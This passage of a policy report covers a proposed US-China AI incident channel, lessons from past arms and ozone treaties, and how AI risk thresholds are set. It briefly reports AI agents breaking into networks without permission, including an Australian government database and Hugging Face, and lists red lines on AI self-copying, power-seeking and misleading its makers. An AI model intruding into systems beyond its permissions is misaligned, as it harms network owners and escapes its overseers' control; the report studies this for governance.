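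4. A Chinese duty officer confirms receipt and passes the message to people who can block the agent and compare the American account with their own evidence.
5. The two sides stay in touch until the agent has stopped, and later review the case in the dialogue.

The Washington agreement does not settle any of this. EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that by the 17th of that month, public statements still had not identified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

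The second step is probably the hardest to agree on. Leaders could use the 1963 hotline for whatever they thought urgent, so it did not need a definition of an incident. It was 1971 before the two governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. A similar promise for AI could start with an equally concrete kind of incident, such as an agent entering a network in the other country without permission.

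The first step has no real equivalent in the nuclear case. Johnson knew where his aircraft were going because the armed forces reported to him. A government may not know what an AI company's agents are doing, and sometimes the company doesn't either. Unless the US government requires companies to report quickly, the American official might learn of the break-in from the Chinese.

A message could also be false. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could blame a runaway agent, and the other side would need its own evidence to tell the difference. Even an honest report would reveal what a model can do and perhaps which software flaw it used, so officials would be tempted to wait until they were sure. By then, the agent could already have done its damage.

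The other side may also refuse to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

A communication channel does not limit the technology, even when it works well. The Soviet Union had roughly 4,000 nuclear warheads when the hotline opened and about 40,000 by 1986. An AI channel could help keep an accident from becoming a conflict, but it would not make either country's models safer.

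### Should the two powers settle terms first?

The main argument for starting with the United States and China is that their companies build almost all frontier models. An agreement between the two governments would therefore cover most of the danger, while a global agreement without them would cover very little of it. Two governments can also negotiate faster than 193. In climate policy, a joint announcement by the United States and China in 2014 helped countries reach the Paris Agreement a year later.

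Supporters of bilateral talks think they can begin before the two countries trust each other. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, worked to keep the American lead in AI, but argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that intense competition makes diplomacy essential. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose modest talks in which technical experts would exchange good practice on shared risks such as cyberattacks and weapons-related misuse. The experts would not negotiate an arms-control deal or discuss export controls or open-source policy.

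That restriction makes talks easier to hold but limits what they can achieve. Open-weight models are one of the main ways dangerous capabilities could spread, so talks that exclude them would leave out a large part of the problem.

The main objection to a bilateral deal is that it would leave out everyone else. Australia would not have learned through a US-China channel about the OpenAI agent that got into one of its government databases. Other governments also fear that the United States and China would write rules that suit themselves, a concern Pakistan raised when it warned about gatekeeping.

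Roytburg reported that Clément Delangue of Hugging Face gave the Security Council an example of what outsiders could lose. During the July attack, his team tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. A deal that restricted such models might make attacks harder, but it could also take a tool away from defenders who had no part in the negotiations.

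This objection is much stronger against shared limits than against a channel for reporting incidents. Australia loses nothing when the United States warns China about a runaway AI agent, and other countries could join the channel later. Limits on models would also affect countries that only use them, so those countries can fairly ask to be heard before the terms are fixed. The United States and China could reasonably start with the channel and testing methods, and bring any proposed limits to a wider forum while other countries can still change them.

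### Would it survive the next dispute?

Critics also doubt that a bilateral arrangement would last, and the record gives them some support. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled a meeting on safety at sea, though the dispute concerned neither subject. The climate talks resumed within months, and the maritime talks in 2024.

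Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, nevertheless take the maritime talks as their model. They find that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending. A break of nearly two years before talks resume may be tolerable for a slow-moving problem, but several generations of AI models could appear in that time, and an incident might well happen.

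Getting the United States to loosen its export controls on chips was one of Xi's main aims for the September visit, according to Roytburg. Instead, the US Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit. The new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said that the H200, from Nvidia's second tier of AI chips, remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

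The summit still went ahead, and its tone was warm. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that both leaders said relations should stay stable, although the dispute over chips remained unresolved. Xi also called for more coordination on AI risks. This is some evidence that a serious quarrel over technology need not end the talks.

This is a weak test, though, because China had little reason to leave a dialogue that had required it to give up nothing, and three days is not long for a government to decide how to respond. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts expected the new chip rules to strain relations after the summit. A harder test would come if the two countries had agreed on a burdensome limit and one then felt cheated in some other field.

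Experts disagree about what to do with the controls. Domino Theory quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, who argues that publicly portraying Chinese AI as dependent on loopholes and illicit extraction will make technical safety talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. Bessent thinks the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

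Unlike the present talks, Mallaby's proposal would give China a reason to accept real limits. But China could abandon its safety promises after receiving the chips, which would be hard to take back. Washington would therefore want to release the chips in stages and check at each stage that China was keeping its promises. Leaving chips out of the talks avoids that problem for now, but the two sides probably can't keep doing so if they ever discuss limits on computing power, because Beijing would have trouble telling such a limit apart from another export control.

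Progress may depend as much on staffing as on politics. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both governments need agencies able to evaluate models and authorise follow-up, and that without them the leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process". The two presidents and a few senior officials have provided most of the momentum so far. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce expires in January.

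## Which earlier agreements on dangerous technologies worked, and why?

The agreements to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals worked, and the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons partly worked. The ban on biological weapons did not stop the Soviet Union from running a vast secret programme, the 1996 ban on nuclear tests has never entered into force, and talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced a rule. These differences come partly from the technologies, which negotiators could not change, and partly from how they designed the agreements.

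### What treaties achieve on average

The famous successes give too hopeful a picture of treaties in general. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in 2022 by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, was the first systematic review of what treaties achieve. They found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects among 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine statistically. Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

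Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the researchers found no measurable effect on average. A few results were the opposite of what the treaties intended. For example, child labour rose among countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, while it fell among those that joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a trade agreement.

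Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that, outside trade and finance, the only treaty design feature associated with better results was enforcement, meaning consequences such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is discouraging for AI, because governments have so far mostly promised each other transparency.

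Trade agreements did well with or without an enforcement mechanism, probably because each country can respond to a broken promise by withdrawing one of its own concessions. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this with disarmament, where one country's cheating concerns every member, so independent inspection is important. A limit on frontier AI would be closer to disarmament than to a trade agreement.

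The study does not prove that most treaties fail. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", which is a weaker claim than their title. To combine outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, they converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A 10% improvement with a standard error of 5% gives a z of 2, and so does a 2% improvement with a standard error of 1%. The z-statistic therefore shows how clearly an effect stands out from chance, but not how large it is. The review also excluded treaties between only two countries, which leaves out most arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union.

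A treaty's effect is also hard to measure because states choose which treaties to join. A treaty looks more effective than it is if only governments that already meant to comply sign it, and less effective if repressive governments sign for the diplomatic credit. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that this selection is a serious problem but argued that a treaty can screen its members and still constrain them. The same problem weakens the finding on enforcement, since states may accept penalties mainly where they expect to comply anyway.

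Studies that measured a treaty's impact from its signing found larger effects than those that started from ratification, and studies that started from its entry into force found no effect. Poirier suggests that the negotiations, with their publicity and contacts between officials, may have more effect than the legal obligation that follows. Governments may also sign at about the time they were going to change policy anyway.

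The review gives a useful warning about treaties on average, but it is a poor guide to any particular one. Research on environmental agreements usually attributes success to a longer list of features. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* includes a budget, a secretariat, a scientific body and the capacity to adapt, as well as enforcement, all of which the ozone treaty had.

### Ozone

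In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone that protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* names the United States, Canada, Norway, Sweden and Finland among the countries that led by example with their own rules. The Vienna Convention of March 1985, a framework convention, committed its members to research and cooperation but set no limits on any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

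The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, after about nine months of negotiation. It required rich countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century. States agreed to this partial cut months before scientists proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole.

Trade limits gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol. From 1 January 1990, *Article 4* (UN Environment Programme) required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from any state outside the treaty. Later provisions also banned exports of the chemicals to outsiders and imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Countries outside the treaty were exempt if they could show that they were meeting its limits. Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* notes that the early members included all the major producers. A country outside the treaty would therefore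 lose its suppliers and its best customers, and the market left to outsiders shrank with each new member.

The Multilateral Fund helped countries that could not afford to change. Developing countries with low consumption already had ten extra years to comply, but China and India wanted more than time. In 1990 rich countries agreed to pay the additional costs of switching, such as converting a refrigerator factory. They set the first three-year budget at $160 million and promised another $80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the fund's governing committee, and a decision needs a majority of each group. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion.

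Expert panels told the members what was happening and what was feasible. One assessed the atmosphere, another the effects on health and nature, and a third the technology and its costs. The technology panel included engineers from the industries that used the chemicals, so governments could learn from them whether, for example, an electronics factory could clean circuit boards without CFCs. The panels are still at work. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists chairs from Britain, the United States and Rwanda, and the full report is due at the end of the year. The UN Panel on AI resembles the first two ozone panels, but no international body yet does the third panel's job for AI.

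The members could also tighten limits without going back to their parliaments. According to a United Nations handbook, an adjustment, which changes the limit on a chemical already in the treaty, binds every member six months after notification, and a two-thirds vote can pass it if consensus fails. An amendment, which adds a new chemical, binds only the countries that ratify it. Members used adjustments to move from halving CFCs to ending them by 2000, and later brought that date forward to 1996. Some adjustments were tiny. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula that capped one group of substitutes.

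Industry's role is harder to explain, because substitutes for CFCs made the treaty much cheaper, while the prospect of a treaty made substitutes worth developing. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, resisted regulation for years and shelved much of its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. It resumed that research when limits looked likely again, and by 1986 it supported an international agreement.

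The United States also had an unusually strong reason to act. Its government estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the country benefits worth dozens of times the cost, even if no other country joined. This matches the case in the earlier worked example where a state holds back whatever its rival does. So the treaty's success doesn't show that good design can overcome a real prisoner's dilemma.

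The results are impressive all the same:

- Members have phased out about 99% of nearly 100 ozone-depleting chemicals, and every country in the world has joined.
- The protocol will prevent around 2 million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030, by an estimate that the International Science Council cites.
- The 2022 scientific assessment expected the ozone over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.
- The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers substitutes that warm the climate, should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

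A single year's ozone hole is a poor test of the treaty. By the World Meteorological Organization's measure (WMO, 2026), the 2025 hole at its worst was more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. ABC News reported that the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade (*Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). The American atmospheric agency NOAA (2026) attributed that to weather and still considers the long-term recovery on track.

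Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has not been perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the gases it bans, had been rising for several years. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Anyone with the right instruments can check for banned gases by sampling the air, but this method can't detect a secretly trained AI model.

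The most fundamental difference between ozone-depleting gases and AI is that the gases had safer substitutes. Destroying ozone was a side effect that no customer wanted, so a gas that cooled a refrigerator without it was a better product. With AI, the dangerous ability is often the useful one. A model that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and developers cannot remove that danger while keeping the ability.

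The Montreal Protocol's institutions would be easier to copy than the conditions it was negotiated under. A fund, a technology panel and an adjustment procedure would make sense for AI. The American Senate also set an encouraging precedent in 2022, when it approved the Protocol's Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, with more than 20 Republicans in favour. But Congress had already passed a domestic law that required much the same cuts, and American manufacturers wanted the amendment.

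### Nuclear weapons

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was also the most ambitious. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from mining uranium to running reactors. The authority could have violators punished, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons only once the controls were working.

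The Soviet Union instead wanted states to ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto. In December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Baruch's plan and the Soviet plan each ordered their steps so that one side took most of the risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its research and opened its territory while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. Stalin was probably determined to have the bomb in any case, so a fairer sequence might also have failed. But any AI proposal that requires the country that is behind to freeze its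 work first will meet the same objection.

The next attempt offered something in return for restraint. President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of the technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. These two jobs can conflict. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Offers to share AI with poorer countries carry a similar risk, though they may still be worth making.

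The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made the exchange legally binding. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep them but had to pursue disarmament talks in good faith. All members had a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

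In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs before joining. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

It is uncertain how much of this the treaty achieved. West Germany and Japan had less need for a bomb because the United States protected them, and the United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their programmes. The treaty probably helped by making a secret programme a violation that other states could act on, and by giving each government some confidence that its neighbours weren't building a bomb. As in the earlier games, this gave assurance to countries that preferred not to race if others didn't.

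The bargain is also unequal, and its weakest part is the promise of disarmament. India has always called the treaty discriminatory. An AI agreement that let the United States and China keep their frontier models but forbade everyone else to build them would draw the same complaint. Pakistan has already made a similar one in its warning about gatekeeping.

Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were weak for its first two decades because inspectors mainly checked the material and sites that a country had declared. Iraq was a member in good standing, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site.

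The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which requires countries that accept it to report far more, including uranium mining and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take swabs to detect enrichment, which leaves particles that are very hard to clean away. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline to join.

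States took six years to agree on this, even though nobody disputed the failure that prompted it. The basic facts of uranium enrichment hardly changed in that time. Anyone designing inspections for AI should expect a similar scandal and much less time to respond.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no means of checking whether countries comply. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because they seemed to add little for a country with nuclear weapons. American officials therefore saw little to lose from a ban, and neither superpower insisted on inspections.

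The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. At its height it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. The West suspected the truth for years but could not prove it, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

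States negotiated an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would miss real cheats, because a laboratory can use the same equipment to make vaccines one month and weapons the next. They also worried that inspections would expose company secrets and American biodefence work. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which does send inspectors into private industry, provides some support for their view.

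The prospects have not improved much. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention already provides a legal basis for making suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, but that consensus on new duties would be hard to reach in today's politics.

This is the most worrying precedent for AI. A copied model takes up less room than a fermenter, and the same model can serve a hospital or an attacker. The objections about company secrets would be almost the same. One important difference is that a small team can grow anthrax, while training a leading model still takes a very large and expensive data centre.

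### The test ban

India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva, where negotiators worked by consensus, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, but the treaty still hasn't entered into force.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not taken effect because 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors or research programmes, must ratify it first. Several nuclear powers wanted this rule to make sure that India, Pakistan and Israel would be bound too. India objected to being named and refused to sign. Pakistan and North Korea have not signed either. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

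The clause was demanding because it required all 44 states to ratify. If each state had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would do so would be about 10% (0.95 to the power of 44). With only two required states, it would be about 90%.

The Montreal Protocol used a different rule. To enter into force, it needed 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. That formula would work badly for AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so under a two-thirds rule based on computing power, a treaty could take effect without China but not without the United States. Requiring both countries by name to ratify would be safer, though it would give each a veto.

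The test ban has still produced a mostly complete monitoring network, which picks up explosions through the ground, the oceans and the air and detected all six North Korean tests. From 1999 to 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion. That fits the finding that a treaty may influence countries well before it becomes legally binding. But stopping was relatively easy for the established nuclear powers, because they had already run hundreds of tests and could maintain their weapons with computer simulations. An AI company that stopped training new models would have no comparable way to keep up.

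### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, are the case closest to frontier AI and the least encouraging. States began discussing them in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus.

After 13 years of talks on autonomous weapons, states met in Geneva in November 2026 to choose what to do next. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, more than 100 states wanted new law, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on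 the Saturday, after an all-night session.

Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it should contain or whether it should be binding. Talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). The decision to start drafting rules is some progress after 13 years, but any member can still block the result.

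Accounts differ on who was responsible. Stanciuc and the Guardian's report emphasise Russia, while Løvold and the JURIST report *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also name the United States. The difference matters little in practice, because under a consensus rule one objection is enough to block agreement.

The consensus rule is only part of the explanation. Autonomous weapons are useful in current wars, and a growing number of countries can build them. The autonomy is in the software, so an inspector looking at a drone could not tell whether it needs a human to approve a strike, and an update could change that overnight. States also disagree about how much human involvement is enough.

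Supporters of a ban could take the matter to the UN General Assembly, as Australia did with the nuclear test ban, or negotiate among willing states. Willing states negotiated the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Five European members that border Russia have since withdrawn because they want mines for their defence. A treaty without the main military powers can change behaviour for a time, but its members may leave when they feel threatened by a power that never joined.

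### How well do the cases carry over to AI?

Five features of a technology explain much of why some agreements worked and others didn't: whether its materials are visible, how many producers it has, whether users have substitutes, how much armed forces want it, and how much experts agree on the danger.

| Case | Visible materials | Producers | Substitutes | Military value | Agreement on the science | Fit with frontier AI |
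|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, in the air | Few companies | Good, within years | Very low | Partial in 1987, then strong | Weak on conditions, good on design |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes: uranium, plutonium, large plants | Few states | Alliances, for some | Very high | Strong | Good for training, weak for copied models |
| Biological weapons | Hardly any | Many possible | Other weapons | Disputed | Strong on the danger | Good, as a warning |
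| Nuclear tests | Yes: explosions can be detected far away | Few states | Simulation, for experienced powers | High | Strong on detection | Weak, except on entry into force |
| Autonomous weapons | No: autonomy is software | Many and growing | Remotely controlled weapons | High | Disputed definitions | Good |
| Frontier AI | Partly: chips and data centres, not copies | Few at the frontier | Narrower systems, for some tasks | High | Partial | – |

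Frontier AI most resembles different rows of the table at different stages of a model's life. While a company is training a model, the closest match is fairly near the nuclear case, with few producers, scarce equipment and a large building that uses a lot of electricity. After someone has published or stolen the model, it is closer to the biological case. An agreement that applies during training and before release therefore has better precedents than one meant to control models already in circulation.

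AI's military value should worry supporters of a treaty most. The ozone agreement, the clearest success, covered chemicals with little military value. The nuclear treaties show that states can sometimes restrain a weapon they value highly, but the five recognised nuclear powers kept their arsenals and set later limits on them in separate negotiations. The more governments come to see frontier models as military assets, the less useful the ozone agreement is as a guide.

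Governments can improve agreement on the science, and the UN Panel may help. The ozone negotiators took a first step without complete proof, but they could measure the chemicals precisely. Testing AI models is still an immature science, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, and small changes in how a tester phrases a question can alter the result.

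### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" have been common since 2023, when OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like it. Critics think the comparison does more harm than good.

A general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses, while a nuclear bomb has one. A country could give up nuclear weapons and keep its power stations, and inspectors could tell the two apart by the material inside. Inspectors have no comparable way to tell a dangerous model from a useful one. Governments also ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies build frontier AI and sell it to millions of customers.

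Nuclear material is also easier to limit by quantity than AI. The IAEA has long treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, and that figure is stable because it depends on physics. The computation needed to reach a given AI ability falls as methods improve. If it halved every eight months, for example, it would fall to one sixty-fourth in four years. Unlike plutonium, a model can also be copied to a thousand places within a day.

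Comparing AI to the atomic bomb could also encourage countries to race. The bomb gave its first owner an enormous advantage, so officials who think of AI as the next bomb may conclude that they have to develop advanced AI first.

One reply is that the comparison with nuclear technology was always more about the supply of computing power than about the models. Scholefield and colleagues quote an earlier description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", which also describes enriched uranium fairly well. A handful of companies make the advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty requiring strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and a network of government institutes with the authority to pause development. They accept that the amount would need regular revision, which partly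 answers the objection about falling computing requirements.

If states keep lowering the threshold for inspection as methods improve, they will eventually have to inspect ordinary companies and universities, which is a much bigger job than inspecting a few dozen giant data centres. The nuclear model would therefore probably give states temporary control over the most advanced systems, perhaps for long enough to build defences, but not the permanent control they have over plutonium.

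The critics have a stronger case about the bargain than about the inspections. The NPT could offer countries civilian nuclear power in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons because the two were separable. With AI, the model that other countries want is often the same one a treaty would restrict.

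## What is a risk threshold, and how is one set?

A risk threshold is a limit, chosen in advance, on how much risk people will accept from an activity, based on both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. American aviation guidance, for example, sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. Frontier AI has no such agreed figure. Governments and companies have mostly relied on limits on things that are easier to measure, such as what a model can do or how much computation its training took.

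### Four kinds of limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes between risk, capability and compute thresholds and gives each a different role. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 about all three types of threshold and about red lines.

| Limit | What it measures | Who can measure it | Main use | How it fails |
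|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | Nobody directly; experts estimate it | Deciding what is acceptable | Estimates differ enormously |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do, such as help make a biological weapon | Testers with good access to the model | Triggering safeguards | Tests miss abilities, or pick up ones that do little harm in practice |
| Compute threshold | Operations used in training | The developer, even before training starts | Picking out models to examine | Better methods reach the same ability with less computation |
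| Red line | Whether a prohibited use or behaviour has occurred or could occur | Testers and incident investigators | Prohibition | Vague wording |

The limits are meant to work together. If a company plans a training run above the compute threshold, it has to notify a regulator and test the model. If the tests show that the model can guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a pathogen, it has crossed a capability threshold, and the company must add safeguards before release. The risk threshold is applied earlier, when somebody decides that this ability, without safeguards, would create more risk than society should accept.

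The experts rated their agreement with 98 statements from −2 to 2. On average they supported capability thresholds (1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and red lines (1.01), but were close to neutral on compute thresholds (0.28), the subject they disagreed on most. Respondents from companies tended to oppose using compute thresholds to pick out models for scrutiny, while the others tended to support it. The survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea at all, so it may overstate support for them.

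Unlike a capability threshold, a red line is a limit that no safeguard makes acceptable to cross. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious losses, or consistently mislead its makers about any of this. Words like "unduly" and "serious" leave much open to dispute. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 came close to the red line on cyberattacks, and whether they crossed it depends on how large a loss must be to count as serious.

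### The arithmetic

In its simplest form, the calculation behind a risk threshold is:

expected harm = probability × severity

Suppose governments agreed that releasing a model may add no more than 10 expected deaths a year. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) The danger is an attack that would kill 10,000 people. Two teams of experts test the same model and agree about everything except how much it adds to the yearly chance of such an attack. One team thinks it adds 1 in 2,000, which gives 10,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5 expected deaths a year, so the company may release the model. The other thinks it adds 1 in 200, which gives 50, so the company may not release it.

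A tenfold disagreement can easily arise without either team making an obvious mistake. Suppose one group attempts the attack each year, has to complete four steps, and would have no real chance without the model. If the first team gives each step a 15% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole plan has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success (0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15). If the second team gives each step a 27% chance, the plan's chance is about 1 in 190. It would be hard to prove either 15% or 27% wrong for any single step.

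Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a fuller version of the formula. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the result of the same calculation without AI. They could fill in the formula for cyberattacks, though largely with their own assumptions. Even the estimate they use for the yearly cost of cybercrime without AI, about $500 billion, has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

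They also multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for a service that anyone can use over the internet, lower for restricted access, and sometimes higher for open weights. If open release tripled the exposure in the example, the first team's 5 expected deaths would become 15, so a model that is acceptable as an online service could be unacceptable as a download.

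The calculation also needs a baseline, since most AI risks add to a danger that already exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers use different baselines, and the choice affects how much total risk a threshold allows. If each new model may add up to 10 expected deaths compared with the models already available, five releases in a row could add 8 each, raising the total by 40 without any of them exceeding the threshold. Koessler and colleagues raise a similar worry about companies that include their competitors' expected models in the baseline, because each company could then justify acting recklessly by predicting that the others will.

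### How much risk is acceptable?

Even with perfect risk estimates, governments would still have to choose how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries mainly use three methods: they look at the risks people already accept, for example by driving, copy a figure from another industry, or weigh costs against benefits. Copying seems to be the most common. Many regulators use the same limit, a one in a million chance per year of an individual's death.

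Existing limits are much less useful as a model for accidents that kill many people at once. The limits for an accident with 1,000 deaths range from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the country and the industry. British regulators consider a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable when companies transport dangerous substances, while the Swiss set that limit at 1 in a billion for tunnels and fixed installations. The difference in activities may explain part of the gap, but a factor of 100,000 between two rich European countries suggests that a negotiation including China and the United States would find it hard to agree on a limit.

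How strict a limit is also depends on which dangers and what period it covers. American regulators used to limit the risk from rocket launches to 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which kept the total about the same. A treaty that applied the same limit separately to each of five AI dangers would permit five times the total risk of one that applied it to all five combined. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's business year but could miss a biological weapon that takes three years to make.

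Many industries reduce the problem by setting two thresholds. In British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, an operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the worked example, if the thresholds were 1 and 100 expected deaths, both teams' estimates would fall between them. Both teams would then tell the company to add safeguards, though they would still disagree about how many.

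American state law has so far specified how severe a catastrophic risk must be, but not how likely. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, uses a threshold ten times as high, 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later rescinded, also used 10²⁶. If 10,000 chips each performed a million billion useful operations a second, they would reach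 the European threshold in about 12 days and the Californian one in about 116.

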